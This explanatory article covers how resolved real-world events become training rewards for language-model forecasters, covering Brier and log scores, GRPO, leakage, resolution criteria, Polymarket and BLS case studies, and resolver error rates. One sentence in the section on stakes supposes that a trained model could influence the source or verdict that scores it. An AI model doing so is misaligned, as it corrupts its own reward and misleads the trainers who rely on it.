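# Real-World Outcomes as Training Rewards for AI Forecasters: What Makes a Resolution Reliable

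## How a forecast becomes a training reward

An AI forecaster is a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing) used to estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a government will fall before the summer or inflation will pass 4%. Statisticians have their own methods for questions with plentiful past data. Other questions require judgmental forecasting, in which someone reads the available information and estimates a probability. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, the best approach in forecasting tournaments until then had been to combine a general-purpose model with a good system for gathering background information. Mantic and several other groups have since trained models on forecasting itself, using real outcomes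 as the training signal. The model states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula converts the two into a reward, a number that the model is trained to increase.

That formula uses a record of the event, called the resolution, rather than the event itself. Getting from a question to a resolution takes several steps. An invented example is the question "Will the national statistics office report an unemployment rate above 5.0% for March, by 30 April?"

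That sentence leaves several details unspecified. Statistics offices publish seasonally adjusted and unadjusted rates, and they revise both. So the question needs resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes. For example, it could resolve Yes if the seasonally adjusted rate, as first published, is strictly above 5.0%, and No if it isn't or if the office has published no rate by 30 April. The criteria also name a resolution source, here the office's monthly release. On the day of the release, a resolver, which may be a person, a vote or a program, finds a rate of 5.1%, applies the rules and records Yes. If the office revises the figure to 4.9% in June, the answer stays Yes because the rules use the first published figure. If the release had been hopelessly ambiguous, the resolver could have annulled the question, withdrawing it so that forecasts on it earn no score.

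*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as a description of an event, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and a resolution criterion for determining which one did. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts the criterion and the resolution date as part of the question. That seems right, because changing a criterion from "as first published" to "as last revised" makes the question about a different event, with a different probability.

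In practice, resolution criteria can be looser. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked recipe for training a forecaster, uses a prompt with slots for the event, some news summaries, the resolution criteria and the closing time. For a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, the criteria slot contains only "The market resolves YES if this condition occurs: Real Madrid." The recipe built that line from the market's name. It presumably means a Real Madrid win, but it doesn't specify whether a win in extra time would count.

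### Scoring a probability

Say the model answers 70% to the unemployment question. The most common scoring method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. An answer of 70% scores 0.09 if the resolution is Yes and 0.49 if it is No. Lower is better, so trainers use its negative as the reward. The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the same answer scores −0.36 if the resolution is Yes and −1.20 if it is No.

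Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed his score for the US Weather Bureau. (His version sums over both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure.) What bothered him was that forecasters under other scoring systems were "hedging" or "playing the system", putting down whatever would score well in place of what they thought. A scoring rule is proper if this doesn't pay. For a forecaster who believes 70% and reports p, the expected Brier score is:

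> 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²
> = p² − 1.4p + 0.7
> = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term is zero only at p = 0.7. Reporting 50% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event and is the same whatever the forecaster reports. For the log score, the slope of the expected reward is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which is also zero only at p = 0.7.

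Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper when reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximize the expected reward. One natural-looking rule that fails this test sets the reward equal to the probability placed on what happened. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports probability p, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 100%. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score has the same defect for forecasts of continuous quantities. Counting right and wrong answers fails more mildly, because the honest report earns as much as any other, but every report above 50% earns the same.

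The same report earns the best expected score under both the Brier and log rules, but the two rules penalize bad reports differently. A Brier score can't get worse than 1, whereas a report of 0% on something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) therefore clip all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the worst log score to about −6.9. They also found that models trained under different proper rules behaved somewhat differently. Mantic, in its post for Thinking Machines, reports steadier training with the Brier score and suspects this is because the score is bounded.

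### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, uses the forecast's score to change the model. A language model's output is partly random, so asking it the same question several times produces different reasoning and different final probabilities. Each attempt is called a rollout. The trainer computes a reward for each rollout, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The adjustment applies to every word of the rollout, including the reasoning, even though only the final probability is scored.

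"Better" here means better than the other rollouts on the same question. That is the idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. If the rollouts on a question earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i, the size and direction of its push, is

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

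Most forecasting work drops the division, for a reason explained below. The table shows four invented rollouts on the unemployment question. The reward is the negative Brier score, and only the mean is subtracted from it. The last column shows the average push if the true probability is 70%.

| Rollout's answer | Reward if Yes | Advantage if Yes | Reward if No | Advantage if No | Average advantage |
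| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.215 | −0.81 | −0.385 | +0.035 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.135 | −0.49 | −0.065 | +0.075 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.065 | −0.36 | +0.065 | +0.065 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.415 | −0.04 | +0.385 | −0.175 |

If the question resolves Yes, training most strongly reinforces the overconfident 90% answer, and if it resolves No, the 20% answer. The 70% answer earns the best average reward only over many questions of this kind, which is why these methods need thousands of resolved questions.

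Dividing by the spread of the rewards changes which forecast is rewarded most. Suppose that training has gone well and the rollouts cluster tightly around 70%. On a No, a small difference between two answers changes the Brier reward more than twice as much as on a Yes (the slopes at 70% are 1.4 and 0.6). The rewards are therefore more spread out on a No, and dividing by the spread weakens the push from No outcomes more than the push from Yes outcomes. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting best-rewarded report when groups are large. In this example, it moves from 70% to about 84%. Once the rollouts cluster at 84%, the imbalance is larger, and the best-rewarded report moves up again.

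Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this effect in a simulation with known probabilities and a log-score reward. With the division, the model learned to answer 99%, the highest answer available, for every category whose true probability was above one half, and 1% for those below. Without it, the answers matched the true frequencies. Ye and colleagues add that with more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. They note that their proof covers only how a model reports a forecast from fixed evidence.

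### Past events as future ones

The unemployment question takes weeks to resolve, and a training run needs thousands of rewards. Most trainers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. A model with a June cutoff must still forecast a November election, even if the trainers have known the winner for a year. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, contrasts this with testing human forecasters, where the only safe procedure is to collect predictions and wait, sometimes for years. Mantic trained on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025, all later than its model's cutoff.

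The cutoff covers only what the model learned in its original training, so any news supplied with the question needs a date limit too. In Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules, one question is whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model gets articles published up to 15 January, and the resolver uses articles published after that date.

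Some trainers know their model's cutoff with more certainty than others. Ye and colleagues cautiously used only events from after their model's public release, since a finished model can't contain later text. The Thinking Machines recipe relies on an early-2025 date that reportedly comes from the model's own output and that the publisher has not confirmed. Even when the cutoff is known, an article published after it may describe an earlier event. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), whose training questions come from news articles, points out that the press reports some things late, such as scientific breakthroughs, which can make them easier to "predict". Uncertain cutoffs and late reporting can both allow leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers.

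A few systems wait for the outcome before assigning a reward. Each day at 20:00, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that should resolve the next day, has the model search the web and answer them, and stores the rollouts. At 20:30 the following evening, it looks up the outcomes, fills in the missing rewards and updates the model. If the source has published nothing usable, the question is not scored. Waiting removes the worry about the cutoff but limits training to events a day ahead.

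### The probability, the event and the record

GRPO was developed for mathematics, where answers can be checked quickly and repeatedly. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof within the same training step, and a computer can do the same for code by running it against test cases. Test suites have gaps, but anyone can rerun them, and the same answer earns the same reward each time. A forecast is harder to score because the event happens only once, so nobody can check whether unemployment would usually have passed 5.0% in a given March. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual problems for this kind of training as deterministic and instantly verifiable, and forecasting as noisy and delayed. Training on past events removes the delay because the outcomes are already known, but the noise remains.

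In mathematics, the right answer is normally the one that earns the reward, but forecasting requires distinguishing between the probability of the event, what happened, and what the resolver recorded.

A forecast's probability always depends on the information used. Ye and colleagues distinguish three forecasts: the best one possible given everything published by a given date, the best one possible given the articles the model found, and the one the model gave. A model can fall short by searching badly or by misjudging what it found. A strictly proper score penalises both errors but does not distinguish between them.

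Outcome noise is the difference between an event's probability and what happened. It is present even when the resolution is correct, because the event itself was a matter of chance. In Levy's example of a die roll, the right probability for a six is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, a rollout that answered 100% gets the highest reward. The correct answer never earns the maximum reward, whatever the roll. Outcome noise is the 0.21 left over in the algebra above. It slows learning but doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected reward.

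A resolution error is a recorded verdict that differs from what happened under the question's criteria. Suppose the office publishes 5.1%, but the resolver looks in the unadjusted column, finds 4.8% and records No. A model that answered 70% then scores 0.49 when it should have scored 0.09. A correct No would also have given it 0.49, so bad luck and a wrong record produce the same score. Comparing rollouts with each other doesn't protect against the error, because they all share the verdict. In the table, the trainer would apply the wrong pair of columns. Ye and colleagues score forecasts on the same event at several dates, with 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events, so a single wrong resolution there spoils about four groups of rollouts on average.

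In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as the resolver, keep it fixed, and never show it the forecasts. They discard events it can't resolve with high confidence, and they argue that its remaining errors add noise without giving the trained model anything to exploit. A forecast can't influence a resolver that never receives it, but the resolver's errors may not cancel out as random noise would. A resolver that misses obscure events will record No for some that happened and will seldom record Yes for one that didn't. A model trained on these resolutions learns how often the resolver finds such events, which is less often than they occur.

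## What a question and its source must provide

Before a trainer can use a resolution as a reward, the question and its source have to meet seven requirements:

1. The criteria lead every careful reader to the same verdict.
2. The source will publish what the criteria call for.
3. The criteria fix which version of a figure counts if the source revises it.
4. Resolution errors are rare, and the trainer knows roughly how rare.
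5. The outcome has a date, so the trainer can tell which information came before it.
6. Neither the forecaster nor anyone with a stake in the outcome can influence the verdict.
7. There are enough different questions, at a cost the trainer can bear.

Wording, publication and revisions are mostly up to whoever writes the question, and a good writer can prevent most failures there in advance.

### One verdict

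The best-documented failures of question wording come from prediction markets, where traders who lose money have a reason to dispute the wording. On Polymarket, a crypto-based prediction market, a share in an answer pays $1 if that answer wins, and holders of a crypto token vote on disputed resolutions. Two of its markets in June 2026 went wrong in different ways.

Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), which holds more than 840,000 bitcoin, would sell any by a given date. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the three sentences of rules from the June contract. The market resolves Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title, and No otherwise. The main sources are information from the company and the public record of Bitcoin transactions, supplemented by a consensus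 of credible reporting.

Galaxy (2026), a crypto finance firm that held Yes shares, gives the timeline for the 31 May contract. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The price of Yes jumped from 10% to about 80%. At 1 p.m. Polymarket added a note that included the sentence "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed verdict of No, which sent the question to a final vote. No received 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

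The dispute was over whether the deadline applied to the sale, which nobody denied, or to the public's knowledge of it. Traders who bet Yes argued that the rules made the company's own information the main source, that this information put the sale before the deadline, and that no rule required an announcement by then. Traders who bet No replied that there was nothing to resolve on when the deadline passed. Some token holders defended the verdict in the same way, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. Galaxy accepts that a market could reasonably work like that, but points out that this one had no such rule when people placed their bets.

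Yes is the better reading of the original text. The lopsided vote is weak evidence against it, because the voters read the rules together with the note, and Galaxy reports that they had never overturned such a note. A trainer who imports this market therefore gets a No label on criteria under which the answer was Yes. A model that answered 10%, the price before the filing, gets a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81.

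The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without dispute, which fits either reading. The readings give different answers only when the deadline falls between a sale and its disclosure. Question writers can easily miss that case, but either meaning is simple to express. "Strategy sells bitcoin by 31 May, according to any filing it makes by 30 June" is about the sale. "By 31 May, Strategy has publicly disclosed a sale" is about the disclosure, and it is less probable because the company must both sell and report the sale by 31 May. Galaxy proposes specifying which kind each market is when it is listed, and not changing that afterwards.

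The Iran market's rules, reproduced in Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 15, 2026?* (2026), were much more careful. The question was whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal by 15 June. The agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or use equivalent language. Explicitly temporary agreements, such as an extension of April's two-week ceasefire, didn't count. A deal would be established if both countries signed or formally adopted a written text, or if both governments gave clear public confirmation that they had definitively reached a qualifying agreement.

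On 14 June, President Trump wrote that the deal with Iran was "now complete". Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum of understanding, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* quotes two passages from the memorandum. One declares "the immediate and permanent end of military operations", and the other commits the two countries to negotiate and reach a final agreement within 60 days. The official signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline.

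Traders who bet Yes relied on the public statements. Those who bet No argued that the deal was interim because it left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions to later talks. On the day of the signing, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, the United States would go back to dropping bombs. Traders also argued about timing, since no one had signed the deal by 15 June and a Yes resolution therefore depended on public confirmation. One losing bettor told Ynetnews that the US government had never officially stated that the fighting was permanently over, and that Iran had said before the deadline that some issues were still open. The token holders resolved the market Yes. The Block reported that Yes had more than 99% of the vote while voting was still open.

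The verdict seems literally correct on the word "permanent", because the criteria depend on what the agreement indicates, and this one used the word. It doesn't matter whether it is the last agreement or whether the peace holds, so Ynetnews's report that the two sides were later attacking each other again has no bearing on the verdict. The timing is less certain, because it's debatable whether a post calling the deal complete clearly confirms a deal that meets the definition. A careful resolver could have reached either verdict, which is a good reason to annul the question for training purposes.

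The Iran criteria were several times longer than the Strategy criteria and still left room for dispute, so length is a poor guide to clarity. A better check is to invent awkward outcomes before the question opens, have several people resolve each one separately, and fix the question if they disagree. Testing a sale made inside the window but disclosed after it would have exposed the gap in the Strategy rules. Testing a text that used the word "permanent" but left the final terms to later talks would have done the same for Iran.

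With thousands of questions, trainers have to automate much of this. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave each draft question to separate language-model agents that could search the web. One graded it for ambiguity on a four-point scale, and another judged whether an agent could later resolve it. A question passed only if it received the top grade from the first and "very certainly yes" from the second. Outside forecasters then rated 149 of the system's questions and still found 12 that were ambiguous or otherwise too flawed to resolve. Such filters help, but trainers still need people to check a sample of the questions.

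### A source that will publish

The invented unemployment question from earlier resolves No if the office publishes no rate by the deadline. In the autumn of 2025, that clause would have decided the answer. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures prices and employment, suspended most of its work. Its *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists what happened to each series. The table gives the main ones for October 2025.

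| Series | October 2025 figure |
| --- | --- |
| Consumer prices, all items | Never published |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | Never published |
| Unemployment rate (national, state and metropolitan) | Never published |
| Real earnings | Never published |
| Payroll employment | Late, with the November figures on 16 December |
| Producer prices | Late, with the November figures on 14 January 2026 |

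The difference lies in how the agency collects the data. It could still gather October's payroll figures from employers afterwards, but the unemployment rate comes from a household survey that nobody conducted for October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* that going back for October's consumer prices would have been costly and possibly inaccurate, partly because its surveys don't rely on people's memories.

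A missing month also affects later months. The agency didn't publish one-month price changes for November where the October value was missing, so a question about monthly inflation in November had no source either. The agency did publish the November index, but calculated it by comparing November's prices with September's, carried forward as if they were October's. It warns that this method can understate inflation when prices are rising, and the effect on rents lasted until April 2026. A resolution based on those figures is correct under its criteria, even if the figures are somewhat inaccurate.

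A question's wording can also determine whether it can be resolved. The agency canceled its October employment release but published October payroll figures in the next one. A question about "payroll employment in October" could therefore still be resolved, though later than planned, while one about "the October employment report" had no source.

A question needs a rule for what happens if its source never publishes the figure. Polymarket's market on October inflation, as shown on the data site Struct, named the October report as its source and had no rule for a canceled release. Shares in the answer "3.0%" still traded at 99.9 cents on the dollar, so traders seem to have been confident that the market would resolve to that answer, even though the October figure doesn't exist. A later market on November jobs, also on Struct, did have a fallback rule. If no November data came out before the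 next month's scheduled release, the market would resolve using the last available month.

A fallback like that suits traders because every bet pays out, but it harms training because it scores a forecast about November against what happened in an earlier month. Defaulting to No means the model is partly forecasting shutdowns. Suppose the chance of unemployment above 5.0% is 70%, and there is an unrelated 5% chance that the office publishes nothing. The right answer is then 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. Annulment loses the question but gives no misleading reward, so it is usually the best choice for a trainer.

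Missing data is a common reason for annulment. When an expert hired by Bosse and colleagues checked 100 of their resolved questions by hand, three needed annulling, all because the required data was unavailable. In one case the shutdown was the cause, and in the other two, the sources that the criteria allowed didn't publish the figure. The automatic resolver had annulled only one of the three. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4% for their own questions and about 8% for Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions.

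A trainer can check most of this in advance. The agency's release calendar shows whether and when a figure is due, and resolving last year's version of the same question shows whether the named source contains it. Software needs a separate test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *BLS handling of missing data* that its data feed has a dash in place of October's value. A program that reads the dash as zero, or defaults to "otherwise No", will record an answer without signaling an error.

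### A rule for revisions

Even a source that publishes on time can change its figure later. The agency that runs the US payroll survey publishes a first estimate of the monthly change in employment about three weeks after the survey period. It then revises the estimate in each of the next two months to include additional employer reports and recalculated seasonal adjustments.

For example, the question "Did US payroll employment rise in June 2025?" has a threshold of zero. The figures below are seasonally adjusted data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The August figure is included because it also crossed zero.

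| Month | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | +147,000 (Yes) | +14,000 (Yes) | −13,000 (No) |
| August 2025 | +22,000 (Yes) | −4,000 (No) | −26,000 (No) |

A model that gave an 80% chance of a rise in June scores 0.04 on the first estimate and 0.64 on the third, which the agency published on 5 September in its *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2025). If the question doesn't specify which estimate to use, either resolution is defensible, and the reward depends on the day the resolver checked.

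Sign changes like these are uncommon. In 2025, the estimate changed sign in two of the ten months that had both a first and a third estimate, and it did not change sign in any month of 2023 or 2024, when job growth was mostly stronger. But the size of the revisions matters for any threshold, and since 2003 the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down. The average monthly gain over the year before October 2026 was 48,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2026). The same release raised September's gain from 29,000 to 60,000, which would flip the answer to a question with a threshold of 50,000. A threshold far from the expected figure avoids most of these flips, but it also makes the question easier.

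The first published figure arrives soon and has an exact date, and later revisions don't affect it. However, a model trained on it learns to forecast an early estimate, including errors that later reports correct. The revised figure is closer to actual employment, but it takes two more months, and even the third estimate can change in an annual update. A question that resolves to the figure "as last revised" therefore needs a cutoff date too. For most training purposes the first figure seems the better choice, though applying one rule consistently matters more than which rule is chosen.

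Commercial contracts often state a rule for handling revisions. Kalshi's *POLITICALECONOMICEVENTS*, a set of contract terms from a regulated US exchange, excludes revisions made after the contract expires. This rule sets a cutoff date but doesn't specify which estimate to use, so the first figure counts if the contract expires soon after the release, but a revised one could count if it expires months later.

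When a model is trained on past events, its questions may be resolved after the agency has revised its figures. A resolver that looks up June 2025 in the agency's ordinary tables in 2026 finds −13,000 and records No, even if the criteria specify the first release. Using archived figures avoids this error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes payroll data arranged by release date, and the San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context* mentions similar archives at the Federal Reserve banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis. Resolving every question from both the archive and the current tables takes little effort, and if the verdicts differ, the question's criteria are worth rechecking.

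### Errors, dates, stakes and supply

A resolver can misapply even good criteria. A trainer can estimate the error rate by drawing a random sample of resolved questions and having a careful person resolve them again without seeing the recorded verdicts. The sample has to be fairly large. Bosse and colleagues found four errors in their 100 questions, which is compatible with a true error rate from 1.6% to 9.8%. The trainer should also count false Yes and false No verdicts separately, since they may not cancel out.

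A trainer needs to know when a question's answer became public, as well as the question's deadline. Strategy sold its bitcoin by 31 May, the public learned of it on 1 June, and Polymarket finalized its verdict on 3 June. A model working from public information has to make its forecast before 1 June. This is simple to arrange for scheduled releases. For example, a market in Solflare's *Jobs numbers in October 2026?* stops trading at 8:29 a.m. on the expected day of the employment report, one minute before the agency publishes it. For unscheduled events, the trainer can record the time of the earliest report and check that everything the model read is older.

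A source's independence depends first on the people who produce it. Kalshi bars three groups from trading on a contract: employees of the agency that supplies the data, people with important non-public information, and people able to influence the outcome. A trainer can make a similar check by listing everyone who could alter the source or the verdict and asking what each would gain by doing so. The trained model belongs on that list if its forecasts or actions can reach anyone else on it.

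Good questions are scarcer than the number generated suggests. Bosse and colleagues' system wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, but only 1,499, or about one in nine, remained after filtering for quality and removing duplicates. Resolving questions by hand is practical for a sample, but hardly for a whole training set. Careful resolution took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance, so the 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, and a set of 10,000, the size Mantic used for training, would take more than 2,100.

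Variety is harder to measure than quantity. Bosse and colleagues grouped their questions into 12 topics and had a language model compare random pairs within each topic. It rated 70% of the pairs completely different and only 2% quite similar. This method catches similar questions but can miss differently worded ones that depend on the same event. The 2025 shutdown, for example, affected questions about inflation, unemployment and real earnings at once. So a trainer should also count how many separate events decide the questions.

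### Comparing the sources

No kind of source does well on all seven requirements. The table compares five that trainers could use.

| Source | Wording and publication | Revisions and corrections | Main concern | Supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official statistics | Clear thresholds and a release calendar, but shutdowns happen | Frequent, usually with archives | The resolver reads the wrong column or estimate | Cheap but repetitive |
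| Market prices | Clear if the criteria name the exchange, the price and the minute | Rare | A large trader can push a price across a threshold | Almost unlimited, with many near-duplicates |
| Sports results | Clear for a finished match; extra time and abandoned games need a rule | Occasional, after appeals or scoring errors | Participants can affect the result | Plentiful but narrow |
| News reports | Often need judgment, and some events get no coverage | Corrections can appear much later | The resolver takes silence for a No | Most varied, and most work to resolve |
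| Platform verdicts | A verdict is ready to copy, but the platform may have changed the rules | Depend on the platform | The verdict may not match the criteria | Varied and cheap, limited to what the platform lists |

A short rule can handle corrections, as Kalshi's sports contracts show. Kalshi resolves football contracts on the first official final result. It may use a corrected result if the original was clearly wrong and the correction arrives before the contract expires, but it ignores later corrections. Kalshi's terms for golf contracts also rank the admissible sources, with the sport's governing body first, followed by broadcasters and news agencies. A ranking settles in advance which source to use when two disagree, and it would work equally well for news reports.

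The forecaster answered the question as it stood on the day of the forecast, so a trainer who uses a platform's verdict to save work should keep the criteria from that day and compare them with the final version. This comparison would flag the Strategy market. It might miss the Iran market, where the complaint was about how the voters read the rules, so it makes sense to check disputed markets manually as well.

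The sources that give the clearest answers tend to produce the narrowest questions. Bosse and colleagues criticize earlier automated question sets for relying on recurring data such as economic indicators and sports statistics, which yields highly correlated or fairly trivial questions. In their own set, the largest topic was regulation and policy, at 22.5%, and another 10% of questions concerned court cases and investigations. Many such events have no official figure to look up, so someone has to read reports and judge what happened.

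Trainers can still use the clean sources to test a resolver that reads the news. They can ask it to determine, from news articles alone, whether payroll employment rose in a given month, and compare its verdicts with the archived official figures. The test will probably understate the resolver's error rate on questions about court cases, because the press covers employment figures far more thoroughly than most court cases.

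## How resolvers reach a verdict and how often they err

Forecasting platforms mostly use staff to resolve questions, Polymarket relies on proposals backed by a vote of token holders, and trainers with thousands of questions often use language models. All three make mistakes, but their error rates are hard to measure because a study has to compare their verdicts with other verdicts, which may also be wrong.

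### Staff on a forecasting platform

At Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. They follow the written criteria, which override the question's background text. If the named source has closed or become inadequate, they look for an equivalent, unless the question rules that out.

Besides Yes and No, the administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. They can also annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, perhaps because its criteria didn't cover what happened. Forecasts earn no score in either case, so a trainer can treat the two the same way.

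Metaculus may resolve a question again if it discovers that the first verdict was wrong given the information available at the time. The rules of some questions provide for a quick verdict based on early election results and a correction if the final count differs. A trainer who copied the first verdict would need to check later for changes.

Metaculus' *Question Writing* guidelines rule out any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. Developers who train forecasters on Metaculus questions therefore mostly get events whose outcomes are fairly easy to look up.

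Metaculus's annulment rate of about 8% is hard to interpret on its own, because it rises both when questions are badly written and when careful staff notice that a question has no fair answer.

### Proposals, challenges and a token vote

Polymarket leaves most of its verdicts to UMA, a protocol that rewards people for correct answers and fines them for wrong ones. Polymarket describes the procedure as follows:

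1. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750. If the answer stands, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A wrong or premature answer loses the bond.
2. For about two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes the resolution.
3. A challenge opens a second round with a new proposal. If nobody challenges that one, it becomes the resolution.
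4. A second challenge sends the question to the holders of UMA's token. They debate for 24 to 48 hours and then vote, which takes about 48 more.

The two-hour challenge window is only a default. UMA gives 15 minutes as an example for a routine sports result, while a review team can extend the window for a complicated political question. Since September 2025, Polymarket has also been able to restrict who may propose an outcome in a market, though anyone can still challenge it. The whitelist is limited to addresses with at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy of 95% or more. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

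Only people who have deposited UMA tokens can vote. They submit encrypted votes during the first 24 hours and reveal them during the next 24, according to UMA's *Voting* guide. UMA's *DVM 2.0* says that voters must use at least 5 million tokens, and 65% of all deposited tokens must go to the same answer, or the question moves to another round. Anyone who votes for a losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their deposit to those who voted for the winning answer.

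A voter therefore earns money by matching the other voters. The designers expect this to produce the truth, because people who can't coordinate in private will tend to settle on the most obvious answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, points out that voters may be afraid to vote for the true answer if large holders have visibly taken the other side. Encryption hides the votes, but large holders can still announce their views during the debate.

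*SoK* reports that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes in late 2025, and that the top 13 had more than 65%, enough to pass a verdict. Nine wallets cast roughly half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. A Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026, which The Defiant summarizes, found that the ten largest wallets had more than half the votes in most disputes. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. One person can own several wallets, so there may be fewer independent judgments than wallets.

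Few markets reach a vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 markets with at least one dispute, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Many disputes are about timing rather than what happened. Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards*, a community handbook, reports that over 80% of disputes end with the answer "too early", meaning that someone proposed a verdict before the question could be resolved.

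For most markets, whoever makes the first proposal is in effect the resolver. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that a single address submitted 66% of proposals made through the whitelist contract in September 2025 and 45% in November. From September through November, first proposals matched the final verdict 99.8% to 99.9% of the time.

The procedure changes its first answer at most 0.2% of the time, but its error rate could be higher. An unchallenged proposal becomes the final verdict, so a wrong answer that nobody challenges counts as a match. Challengers must risk $750, so in a small market hardly anyone may have a reason to check. Checking a random sample by hand is therefore especially useful for small markets.

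### Language models that search the web

A language model can read the criteria, search for evidence and return a verdict within minutes. Crypto developers call such a system an AI oracle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an accuracy of 89.3% for one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 98.2% for the answers people submit to UMA. The AI oracle got 99.7% of sports questions right, but it was less accurate on questions about which of two events came first, or how often a politician would say a certain phrase at a rally. GPT-4o is an old model, so these numbers are most useful as a guide to which questions are hard.

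Bosse and colleagues' study, published by the forecasting company FutureSearch in January 2026, is more informative because a person checked the results. Its 1,499 questions concerned events between mid-October and the end of December 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug. The resolver worked in two stages in mid-January:

1. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question separately. Two had the same prompt, and the third had a different one.
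2. If the three didn't all agree, a fourth agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker.

The Gemini agents' verdicts differed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When a majority of the agents agreed on one of these questions, Opus's verdict matched theirs 74% of the time. The system recorded 436 questions as Yes, 1,058 as No and five as annulled.

The four errors that Bosse and colleagues' expert found in a random 100 of these questions were as follows:

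| What the system recorded | What the expert concluded | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes or No | Annul | 2 |

From this they estimate an error rate of 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). The estimate is slightly above the observed 4% because they start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one error and one correct verdict to the data, giving 5 errors out of 102.

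The sample is too small to tell whether the system leans towards Yes or No. If it had the same mix of outcomes as the full set, it contained about 29 true Yes events and 68 true No events. One mistake of each kind would then mean that the system recorded around 3% of true Yes events as No and around 1.5% of true No events as Yes. One more error in either group would change the comparison substantially.

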